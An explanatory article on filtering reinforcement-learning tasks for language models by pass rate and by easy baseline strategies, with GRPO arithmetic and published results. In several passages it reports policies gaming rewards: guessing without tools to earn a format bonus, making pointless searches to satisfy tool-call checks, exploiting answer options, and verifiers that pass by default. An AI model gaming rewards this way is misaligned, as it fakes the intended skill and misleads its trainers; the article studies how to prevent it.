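# Filtering reinforcement learning tasks by what easy strategies can solve

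## What does it mean to filter tasks by an easy strategy?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making the behavior that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models use it for mathematics, programming and web research because a program can often check the final answer against a known one. When the score depends only on the answer, a model can score well by guessing, by recalling the answer from earlier training, or by following a surface cue in the question. One remedy is to filter the tasks by an easy strategy. Before training starts, the trainer tries the strategy on every task, discards the tasks where it works, and trains the model on the rest.

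One example is in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which documents the full training recipe of an Amazon language model. One stage was meant to teach the model web research. The questions were "multi-hop", meaning that the answer depends on several facts from different places, and the model could make up to 100 calls to its tools (a search engine, a page reader and a small Python interpreter) before answering. The team started with 36,614 questions with known answers and gave the model eight tries at each with the tools switched off. The model answered roughly a quarter of them correctly at least once, either from memory or, probably in some cases, by a lucky guess. The team removed these questions because the model could answer them without research.

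The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which in the Amazon case included the model's searches, the pages it read, its reasoning and its final answer. Reasoning that the model writes out in intermediate steps before answering is called chain of thought. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, and the verifier decides whether the result earns it. For a mathematics problem, the verifier can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers. In the Amazon case, it was a second language model that compared the policy's answer with the reference answer and could give partial credit.

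The pass rate of a task is the share of attempts, or rollouts, that a given model or strategy gets right. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected reward when every rollout earns either 0 or 1. Trainers estimate it by counting, so six correct rollouts out of eight give 0.75.

The intended skill is the ability the trainer wants the policy to acquire. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward on many training tasks without that skill. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the word earlier, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Recalling an answer fits that description, since it works on famous facts and fails on last week's news. But whether recall is a shortcut depends on what the trainer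 wants. A trainer who wanted a knowledgeable model would count it as the intended skill.

### Why the reward cannot separate the two

Suppose the policy makes two rollouts on the same question. In one it searches, reads three pages and works out the answer, and in the other it writes down the same answer from memory. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so both rollouts get the same score. Training then makes both kinds of behaviour more likely, and reinforces more strongly the one that appears more often among the rewarded rollouts. More training on the same question does not help, because the reward is the same whichever route the policy takes. The reward can separate the two only on a distinguishing task, where the shortcut and the intended skill lead to different rewards.

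*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect before the current wave of reasoning models. The DeepMind study trained one model on grade-school word problems using its own solutions whenever the final number was right, and trained another to imitate solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the first model and 22.3% for the imitator. But when human annotators read solutions that had reached the correct number, they found at least one mistaken step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. The annotators disagreed a good deal, so the exact gap deserves little weight. The result for a third model is perhaps more informative. It imitated the human solutions first and then trained on final answers, and 12.1% of its solutions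 with correct answers contained a mistaken step. The outcome reward mostly preserved good reasoning that the model had already learned, but did much less to produce it.

A more recent experiment asked if the policy uses its written reasoning at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the chain of thought short at successive points and checked how far the probability of the model's final answer moved. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. By the end of training, on 18 of the 40, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference. The team also trained the same model to answer directly, with no chain of thought. On the tasks where the reasoning had the least influence on the answer and was too vague for an outside reader to follow, the direct version did about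 as well or better. So accuracy can climb while the skill that the trainer thinks is improving stands idle. (Some of these puzzles may simply not need written reasoning, in which case they were poor material for teaching it.)

An obvious response is to reward a correct answer only if the policy also reached it in the intended way. Chang and colleagues also did this, giving a positive reward only to rollouts with at least two successful tool calls. They concede that a policy can still run two pointless searches and then give a memorised answer. An earlier version of their reward included a small bonus for using the required answer format, and the policy learned to get the bonus by guessing without tools. Such conditions check for outward signs of the skill, which are easier to fake than the skill itself. Choosing questions that can't be answered from memory avoids this problem, at least in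 principle, because a policy that only fakes the skill gets no reward.

### Two ways for a task to be easy

A high pass rate has two possible explanations, and most of what follows about filters depends on keeping them apart. The policy may already have the intended skill, so that it researches the question competently every time. Or a different and cheaper strategy may solve the task. In the former case more practice wastes computing time. In the latter it can teach the wrong thing, which seems to me clearly worse, 

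since wasted computing at least shows up on a bill.

Each kind of ease has its own filter. A difficulty filter runs the policy as it will run in training and keeps the tasks whose pass rate falls in a chosen range; Bae and colleagues give 0.25 to 0.75 as an example. A baseline filter runs a baseline strategy, which is a deliberately limited solver such as the policy with its tools switched off, and discards the tasks it solves. The tasks that remain after either filter are the retained set.

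The trouble is that one measured pass rate often mixes the two kinds of ease. If the policy takes the shortcut in a share s of its rollouts on a task and uses the intended skill in the others, then its pass rate on that task is

pass rate = s × (success rate of the shortcut) + (1 − s) × (success rate of the skill).

A difficulty filter measures only the left-hand side of the formula, so it treats two questions alike if the policy answers each correctly in six of eight rollouts, a pass rate of 0.75. Suppose one question asks for the date of a famous battle, and the policy runs a search, ignores the results and answers from memory. The other asks about an obscure local election, and the policy follows a trail of pages to the result. Without tools, the pass rate stays the same on the battle question but drops to about zero on the election question. The formula is a simplification, because a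 real rollout can recall a likely answer and then search to confirm it, and trainers may reasonably disagree about whether that counts as research.

The Amazon pipeline ran the baseline filter first and the difficulty filter second. After the tool-free pass, the team gave the policy eight tries per question with its tools on. It solved 31.4% of the questions every time and never solved 15.5%. The questions it always solved had already passed the baseline filter, in which the policy made eight attempts from memory, so their ease seems harmless and probably means the policy could already do the research. Chang and colleagues kept the roughly 2,200 questions that the policy answered correctly in one, two or three of the eight tries with tools.

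Without the tool-free pass, that last step could have kept questions that the policy answers only from memory. If the policy could not research a question successfully but recalled the answer in two rollouts out of eight, the question's pass rate of 0.25 would fall inside the range the team kept. It would look like ideal training material, hard but solvable, but training on it would reward only recall. A low pass rate therefore doesn't prove that the model solved the task as intended when it succeeded. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that on tasks where the model's initial success rate was low, the reasoning behind its correct answers was worse, as graded by another language model.

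How much the two kinds of ease get mixed together depends on where the tasks come from. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on several public question sets, allowing it to reason but not search. The model correctly answered 48.2% of the questions from TriviaQA, 32.0% of those from Natural Questions, and 7.4% of those from MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together. If a trainer uses trivia questions to teach a model to search, the pass rates will measure the model's memory to a large extent.

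### The procedure

A baseline filter takes four steps:

1. Choose a baseline strategy that can earn the reward without the intended skill.
2. Sample it several times on each task and let the verifier mark the answers.
3. Discard every task on which its pass rate exceeds a threshold.
4. Train the policy on the retained set.

The first step, choosing the baseline, takes the most judgement because it relies on the trainer's guess about which shortcut the policy would take. Switching off the tools tests for recall, and forbidding the chain of thought tests for guessing, but neither detects a shortcut that runs through the tools themselves. A test for recall should use the policy or a close relative of it, because another model will have memorised different facts.

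*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classes a solution as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes while a hint or loophole is present and fails once the researchers remove it. A baseline filter applies similar logic in reverse, removing the means that the skill needs and checking whether the answer still passes. This is practical because the trainer only has to know what the skill requires and doesn't have to find the loophole. But the result applies to the task, not to any particular rollout. A question can be answerable from memory even though the policy, given its tools, would have researched it properly.

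Which tasks a filter removes depends on both the threshold and the number of samples. Amazon's rule, which removes a question after a single success in eight tries, amounts to a threshold of zero. This rule is strict, but if the baseline solves a task one time in twenty, the task still has a 66% chance (0.95 to the eighth power) of staying in. Measuring the success rate more precisely takes more attempts. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, made 128 attempts at each mathematics problem, and found that the success rate from 64 attempts was within five percentage points of the rate from all 128 over 90% of the time. With 40 attempts, this fell to around 80%.

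Filtering leaves a set of tasks on which the chosen shortcut mostly fails. If the policy can solve one of these tasks by the intended skill, it is a distinguishing task, and the reward favours the right behaviour. If the policy cannot solve the task at all, no rollout gets any reward. Under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method that scores each rollout against others on the same task), the policy then learns nothing from that task, which is one reason to run a difficulty filter afterwards.

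### Where the two filters come from

The difficulty filter comes from curriculum learning, the practice of ordering training examples from easy to hard. The idea goes back at least to 1993, when Jeffrey Elman trained a small network on a simple grammar and argued that it had to "start small"; other researchers disputed his conclusion in 1999. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named and defined the practice in *Curriculum Learning*. A curriculum puts a weight between 0 and 1 on each example, starts with most of the weight on easy ones, and never lowers a weight until all of them equal 1. In one of their experiments, a network learned to classify shapes, beginning with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and moving on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. It did best when it spent half the available training time on the simple shapes, and poorly when it trained on them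 alone. Unlike a filter, which permanently excludes some examples, this kind of curriculum ends with the full set. The 2009 paper gave no general definition of "easy", but in reinforcement learning the learner's own success rate can provide one. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach points in a maze, and at each stage favoured goals that it currently reached between 10% and 90% of the time. This is effectively a difficulty filter, and it has the same limitation, because a success rate does not record how the learner succeeded.

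The baseline filter has a shorter history, tied to the training of language models on checkable answers, and the DeepMind comparison of 2022 is an early example. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for replacing the learned reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer, with a function that checks the answer. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rule-based rewards for correct answers and formatting, and its developers deliberately used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks. A fixed rule is harder to fool than a learned model, but it still checks only the result, so whether that result is meaningful came to depend more on the choice of tasks. The same month, *Kimi k1.5* (2025) described two separate checks on its training questions, a pass rate to measure difficulty and a test of whether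 a model could guess the answer without any chain of thought. Pass rates have since become routine, and *DE-Venus* (2026) describes them as the common measure of difficulty in systems of this type.

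## Why do tasks that are always or never solved teach nothing?

GRPO trains a policy by comparing its rollouts on the same task, so the policy learns nothing from a task when all the rollouts earn the same reward. The same arithmetic explains why many trainers look for tasks that the policy solves about half the time.

### How GRPO scores a rollout

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, has the policy answer each question G times and turns the reward r of each rollout into an advantage:

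advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a second network to predict how well the policy should do at each point. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean reward instead.

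Suppose G is 8 and a rollout earns either 0 or 1. If four rollouts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases that advantages are larger when the rewards in a group vary less. This strongly reinforces a rare success, which is desirable unless the success was luck.

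If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero.

For a task with pass rate p, all G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a group without any signal is therefore

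p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The second column below gives this chance for eight rollouts, and the next part of the section explains the other two. Each row also applies to one minus its pass rate, so pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same values.

| Pass rate p | Chance that all 8 rollouts get the same reward | p(1 − p) | Square root of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.21 | 0.46 |
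| 0.9 | 43% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

Tasks that are always or never solved teach nothing only when the training signal depends solely on whether the answer is correct. Many trainers add a small reward for formatting, so a group of eight wrong answers can still teach the policy to format its answers. Some also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which applies to every task regardless of its rewards. *No Prompt Left Behind*, a conference paper that *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) cites, uses the entropy of the policy's output (how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible continuations) to give a nonzero advantage to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

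### Where the factor p(1 − p) comes from

A short calculation shows how much signal a group with mixed results carries. Each rollout has a direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes that rollout more likely. A training step adds up these directions, each multiplied by its rollout's advantage. Let S be the average direction over successful rollouts and F the average over failures.

Leave out the division by the standard deviation for now. In a large group the mean reward is p, so a success has advantage 1 − p and a failure has advantage −p. Successes make up a share p of the rollouts and failures a share 1 − p. The expected step is therefore

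p × (1 − p) × S − (1 − p) × p × F = p(1 − p) × (S − F).

The factor p(1 − p) is also the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. In a group of G rollouts, the mean includes the rollout being compared with it, which multiplies the step for every task by the same factor of (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for eight rollouts.

Now put the division back. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so dividing by it leaves the square root of p(1 − p) in front of S − F. The peak stays at 0.5, but the curve is much flatter. Without the division, a task at p = 0.9 has 36% of the weight of a task at 0.5, and with it 60%. At p = 0.99 the figures are 4% and 20%. So full GRPO has a weaker preference for the middle than the simpler version does. (In small groups the square root is an approximation.)

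### From variance to improvement

*LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) calls p(1 − p) the "learnability" of a question and connects it to how much the policy can gain from one step. If the step is small, the gain in expected reward is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement). *LILO* proves that this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a measure of how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. The proof assumes that certain terms are uncorrelated, but for methods that give a whole rollout a single advantage, the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality without that assumption.

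The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a question with learnability near zero cannot help much, but one with high learnability may not help either. Foster and colleagues point out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes p(1 − p) from the bound, so for standard GRPO the theorem gives no reason to prefer questions with intermediate solve rates. The square root in the expected step still gives a weaker reason. Foster and colleagues add that several teams trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results did much better without the division.

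Bae and colleagues take another route. They consider training that rewards correct answers and charges the policy for moving away from its starting point, at a price β per unit of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They then ask how far the best policy under that objective lies from the starting one. The exact answer is

ln(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β,

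and their proposition says it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5. A policy that always or never succeeds is already optimal, so the distance is zero.

The zeros at pass rates of 0 and 1 are well supported, but the peak in the middle is less certain. The proof relies on an expansion that holds only when β is large. Even then, the formula is better treated as an approximation than as a lower bound, because at p = 0.5 the exact distance is always slightly smaller than the formula gives. In practice trainers set β very low. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, and at that value the exact distance is greatest when the pass rate is about 0.04, because a policy that rarely succeeds has further to go. The theoretical case for tasks of middling difficulty therefore rests on the size of a single step, while the remaining distance favours harder tasks. Experiments would have to show whether the hardest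 tasks give the best final model.

### Screening before training

The simplest difficulty filter runs once, before training starts. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used one for a 32-billion-parameter model in *INTELLECT-2*. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward barely rose when they trained on a full set of mathematics problems. It rose clearly when they kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. This difference is hard to interpret because the two curves show average reward on different sets of problems. Problems that the model always or never solves keep the average from changing much, however much the model learns from the others. A test on a common set of new problems would have been more convincing.

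The team then used the same 7-billion-parameter model to screen the data for the large run. The policy in that run was QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, so some problems that were moderately hard for the small model were probably easy for QwQ-32B. A second filter during training could remove these.

Even a well-matched screen goes out of date as the policy improves. Bae and colleagues compared screening tasks before training with filtering them during training, in both cases keeping tasks with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 26.3% without a filter, 26.3% after screening with the starting model, 28.4% after screening with a larger model, and 29.8% with filtering during training. The policy in training kept failing about half its attempts at the batches chosen during training,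 but the starting model failed increasingly often on later batches. Screening with the starting model would have removed some of those later tasks, which helps explain its lower score.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling, the most common filter that runs during training. At each step, the system draws tasks and makes 16 rollouts on each. It discards any task with 0 or 16 correct answers and keeps drawing until it has 512 tasks with mixed results, then updates the policy. A discarded task can come up again later.

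Replacing the discarded tasks helps, even though they would have added nothing to the step, because without replacements the useful part of the batch shrinks and the step becomes noisier. If the policy had a pass rate of 0.99 on every task, only about 76 of the 512 groups would contain a failure, and only those would contribute to the step. The share of fully solved tasks kept rising during training, so the problem gets worse as the policy improves.

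The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaging the scores from 32 runs of the full set. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes to the method raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling last raised it to 50%. This was the largest gain from any single change, although adding the changes in a different order might have produced different gains. The extra rollouts did not slow training overall, because the policy needed fewer steps.

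*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling with groups of eight. However, the procedure it describes can remove all the correct answers to a question and leave the wrong ones. DAPO keeps or discards the whole group, so the experiment may not have tested DAPO's version of dynamic sampling.

The filter seems to have affected whether training worked at all on problems with images. *MM-Eureka* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about 15,600 school mathematics problems with pictures, using eight rollouts per problem. When problems whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong were filtered out, the accuracy reward rose steadily. Without the filter, the reward rose at first and then fell almost to zero, while the answers became much shorter. The paper shows this comparison only in training curves, without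 benchmark scores. Even with the filter, the 32-billion-parameter model tended to collapse until the researchers added a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Meng and colleagues also counted how often the large model solved each problem in a mathematics test set before and after training. Training made the model much more reliable on problems it had already solved at least once in eight tries, but the number of problems it never solved hardly changed. Because these were test problems, the result doesn't directly measure what the model learned from unsolvable training tasks, but it fits the idea that this kind of training mostly makes existing successes more frequent.

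### Narrower windows

If the learning signal peaks at a pass rate of p = 0.5, a trainer might also discard tasks with only a few successes or a few failures. Bae and colleagues tested five symmetric ranges of pass rates and several one-sided ones. They kept the thresholds fixed but remeasured pass rates under the current policy, so the selected tasks changed as the policy learned.

Every symmetric window beat unfiltered training, which averaged 26.3%. Removing only the uniform groups raised the average to 27.3%. Narrowing the window to 0.1–0.9, 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.7 raised it further, to 28.4%, 29.8% and 30.1%, while the narrowest window, 0.4–0.6, gave 29.9%. The effect was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.6% without a filter and 41.8% with the 0.3–0.7 window. The best windows passed the peak score of unfiltered training in fewer than half the steps, although the narrowest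 needed so many extra rollouts to fill each batch that it took longer overall.

All the one-sided filters did worse than no filter, with averages between 23.8% and 25.9%. Bae and colleagues take this as a sign that training needs a balance of successes to reinforce and failures to discourage. But one of these filters removed only the tasks with no successes, which by the arithmetic above carry no signal about the answer, so removing them should not hurt. One possible explanation is that the team also rewarded formatting and consistent use of English, so attempts at those tasks could still teach something. Another is noise, since one more correct answer on the 30-problem AIME test moves the five-test average by 0.7 points. Symmetric windows probably are better than one-sided ones, but the ranking among the better windows could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

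Foster and colleagues rank tasks instead of setting thresholds. At each step, LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, makes eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest estimated p(1 − p). They tested this with three training methods on two small models:

| Method and training set | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to the old best |
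|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixture. VinePPO is a version of PPO that replaces the prediction network with extra rollouts. The gains are modest but consistent. GRPO has the smallest speed-up, as one might expect from its flatter curve, but it also ran on a different model and dataset. The method's extra attempts lengthened a PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, but on MATH it still reached the old best in about half the time.

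Other results from the same team show the limits of choosing learnable questions, those a model solves only some of the time. On GSM8K, the policy got almost 95% of the training questions right but fewer than 60% of the test questions, and choosing learnable questions did not narrow the gap. A model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning hardly improved when the team trained it on the questions it still solved inconsistently.

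A stricter ceiling on pass rates can also help one training method and leave another almost unchanged. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) introduces an alternative to GRPO that splits each group into its best-scoring rollouts and the rest, and trains the policy to favour the former. With eight rollouts per task, this method averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when training kept only tasks on which at most half the rollouts succeeded, and 58.9% when it removed only groups with uniform results. DAPO, trained on the same data from the same 4-billion-parameter model, scored 61.5% with the ceiling and 61.8% without it. Zhang and Stratos suggest that GRPO-style advantages already shrink the influence of successes on easy tasks, so the filter helps their own method more.

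### Permanent removal and weighted sampling

Dynamic sampling keeps using rollouts on tasks that the policy mastered long ago. To avoid this, Zhang and Stratos permanently remove any task whose success ratio exceeds 0.8, which means seven or eight successes out of eight. However, their printed algorithm counts the rollouts that share the highest reward in the group, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. As printed, the algorithm would therefore also mark a task as mastered if all eight rollouts gave wrong answers in the right format. They presumably didn't intend this, since their text describes hard tasks as coming back later.

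*Kimi k1.5* screens problems and also adjusts how often each one comes up. A fine-tuned model first answers every problem ten times, and the developers use the pass rates to remove most of the trivial problems. Training then starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, guided by labels such as school grade. The system also records the policy's success rate on each problem and samples problems in proportion to one minus that rate.

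This last rule differs from p(1 − p) for hard problems. It samples a problem that the policy never solves twice as often as one it solves half the time, although the unsolved problem provides no signal about the answer. Kimi's training method subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the signal per visit follows p(1 − p). Multiplying by the sampling weight, 1 − p, gives p(1 − p)², which peaks at a pass rate of one third. The rule therefore shifts training towards moderately hard problems and wastes some rollouts on impossible ones. Those rollouts may still be worthwhile, because a problem with no successes so far could have a pass rate slightly above zero, and only further attempts can reveal that.

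### How far to trust a measured pass rate

All of these filters estimate a task's solve rate from a handful of rollouts. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that 16 rollouts all fail is 0.95^16, or about 44%. A filter that discards tasks with no successes will often discard such a task, even though the policy can sometimes solve it. With 64 rollouts, the number DeepSeekMath used, the chance drops to about 4%.

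Long tasks are especially likely to look impossible. If a task takes 50 steps and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of such tasks, the training signal shrinks exponentially relative to its noise as the number of steps grows. The paper proposes training on short versions first and lengthening them once the policy masters each stage.

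Filters also make errors on tasks in the middle of the range. Bae and colleagues' narrowest window accepts seven, eight or nine successes out of 16, and a task with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 falls outside it 45% of the time. The effect of such an error depends on the filter. The policy misses one visit to the task under dynamic sampling, but loses the task for good under screening or permanent removal. Under Zhang and Stratos's rule, a task that the policy solves 60% of the time has an 11% chance of removal at each visit, and about a 43% chance of removal within five visits.

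*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling with a fixed group size concentrates on a narrow band of medium-difficulty tasks, because the policy rarely solves hard tasks in so few attempts. It gives difficult tasks more rollouts, which takes more compute but finds some of the successes that a smaller group would miss. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of the rare correct answers without changing the number of rollouts.

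### The pass rate does not identify the strategy

More rollouts would give a better estimate of p, but p measures only how much the rewards vary. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just flipped landed on heads or tails. The model is right about half the time, so the question has the highest possible learnability, but there is no skill to learn from it.

In the expected step p(1 − p)(S − F), the factor p(1 − p) sets the size and S − F sets the direction. Shortcuts can affect that direction because S averages over all rewarded rollouts, including those where the policy remembered or guessed the answer instead of working it out.

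Suppose the policy answers the earlier questions about the famous battle and the obscure election from memory in half its rollouts and does research in the other half. On the battle question, memory succeeds 90% of the time and research 10%, perhaps because the search engine returns pages about a different battle. On the election question, memory succeeds 10% of the time and research 90%, so both questions have a pass rate of 0.5. Before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a strategy's rollouts is that strategy's success rate minus the pass rate. This is +0.4 for memory and −0.4 for research on the battle question, and the reverse on the election question. Training on the battle question therefore teaches the policy to rely on memory exactly as strongly as training on the election question teaches it to do research.

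## How do trainers find the tasks an easy strategy can solve?

The battle question and the election question both have a pass rate of 0.5, so trainers need a second measurement, from a solver that lacks the intended skill, to tell them apart. Developers have published methods that forbid the model to reason, remove questions whose form makes them easy to guess, take away the search tools, or run a weak model beside a strong one. Each method catches some shortcuts and misses others, and the results depend a good deal on where the trainer sets the threshold.

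### Answering without reasoning

Some hard problems have simple answers, so a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Kimi k1.5* uses a guessing test to find such problems in general question answering. The developers prompt a model to guess the answer without any chain of thought, and remove the question if any of eight guesses is right. They found that eight guesses remove most of the questions that are easy to game in this way. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) applies the same rule to a training set drawn largely from mathematics and science, using small models to guess.

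If a single guess is right with probability q, and the guesses are independent, the chance of removal is

1 − (1 − q)^8.

The chance of removal is 34% at q = 0.05 and 90% at q = 0.25, and it passes one half at about q = 0.083, or one correct guess in twelve. So the filter removes most four-option questions but keeps most questions that a model guesses correctly one time in twenty. With 32 guesses, the chance of removal at q = 0.05 rises to 81%. But even a question that a model guesses correctly once in a hundred tries then has more than a one in four chance of removal, and the trainer may run short of questions.

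Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nearly the opposite rule in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. On the 2024 AIME, they gave each model up to 1,024 tries at a problem and counted it as solved if any try was right. To screen the problems, they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each one many times without a chain of thought. They removed problems that the model answered correctly occasionally (less than 5% of the time, for example) but kept those it answered correctly often. This removed 12 of the 30 problems.

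The two rules differ because lucky guesses do harm at different success rates. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a blind guesser has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. A problem that a model can only guess would therefore often count as solved. A problem with a high direct success rate does less harm, because the model can probably also solve it by reasoning. In training, each rollout earns its own reward, so guessing is rewarded far more often on a question that the model guesses correctly half the time than on one that it guesses correctly once in a thousand tries. Kimi's rule therefore targets high values of q, and the rule of Yue and colleagues targets low ones. Low values can still matter in training when the policy never solves the problem by reasoning, because a lucky guess is then the only success in its group.

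After filtering, Yue and colleagues read every solution that reached the correct answer to the hardest remaining problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the model before reinforcement learning had at least one valid solution for five of its six problems, and the trained model did for four of its six. So the models still solved some problems only by luck, though the sample is tiny.

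Kimi's rule also discards questions that a model answers directly because it can solve them without writing out any steps, such as a short sum. This is a small loss if the aim is to teach written reasoning. But the choice of guesser matters, because a large policy can do some sums this way that a small model can't, so screening with small models leaves some of these questions in. Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of an open-weight model, accordingly lists "answerable without chain of thought" among the flaws that depend on which model is being trained.

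A bigger gap in the guessing test is that a shortcut can run through the written reasoning itself. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested odd numbers nearby until a run of six primes fitted. A model could hardly do this in a single guess, so the question would pass Kimi's test, yet the solution skips the number theory that the problem was supposed to exercise. (Whether this is cheating is debatable. Plenty of mathematicians would start the same way.)

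Across the frontier models Ren and colleagues tested, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from searching, enumerating, or guessing and checking. These methods were more common on harder problems and on problems with short, easily checked answers. The counts come from an automatic judge that agreed with human experts about three quarters of the time and flagged slightly fewer solutions than they did.

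For tasks that involve tools, the simplest baseline is to do nothing. The Reflection Team ran a script that took no action on each of their terminal tasks, in which the model works by typing commands, and required it to earn zero reward in all five attempts. This check catches only tasks whose verifier passes by default. To find less trivial exploits, the team built an agent that tries to cheat.

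### Rules about the form of a question

Running a model on every question costs money, and a glance at the question often shows that guessing would work. Kimi's developers exclude multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions outright. The Reflection Team go much further. They started with over a million mathematics and science questions, and their rules for guessable ones remove:

- yes/no and multiple-choice questions;
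- questions whose wording hands the reader a short list of candidates;
- questions that by their nature have few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix;
- questions whose reference answer is unusually common across the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π;
- questions that a model can answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula;
- questions that accidentally give the answer away.

Their reason is that guessable questions can teach the policy to guess inside its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer. A policy with that habit gains little from thinking for longer, which is a serious problem for developers relying on longer reasoning to improve the model. The argument is plausible, but it is the team's account of their own practice. A comparison of two training runs that differed only in whether they included guessable questions would be much stronger evidence.

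*Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) describes turning programming tasks into reasoning problems. The team removed questions with eight or fewer possible answers, and had a 72-billion-parameter model vote on whether each question looked easy to guess. A question with nine equally likely answers would pass the eight-answer cutoff, but Kimi's test would probably remove it, because eight blind guesses would find the right answer 61% of the time.

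Rules that filter tasks by their form discard useful tasks along with those an easy strategy can solve. For example, a rule against questions with few possible answers would remove one that asks for the rank of a six-by-six matrix, because the rank must be a whole number from 0 to 6, even though finding it usually takes a calculation. A developer with a million questions can spare the useful ones it loses, but a smaller team may not be able to.

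Automatic grading can also conflict with these rules, because it works best on short answers. The Reflection Team removed questions that require a proof or an explanation, and had a model rewrite some requests for a derivation as questions with a brief, checkable answer. In their example, "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" becomes a question about what the moment of inertia is. Many physics students know that formula by heart, so the rewritten question can be answered by recitation, which the team's other rules are meant to prevent.

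There is good evidence for the case against multiple choice. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the same questions with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gain. A model that can answer half of a set of four-option questions without seeing the options would score 62.5% with them if it guessed blindly on the rest. Nearly every model scored higher than this calculation predicts for it.

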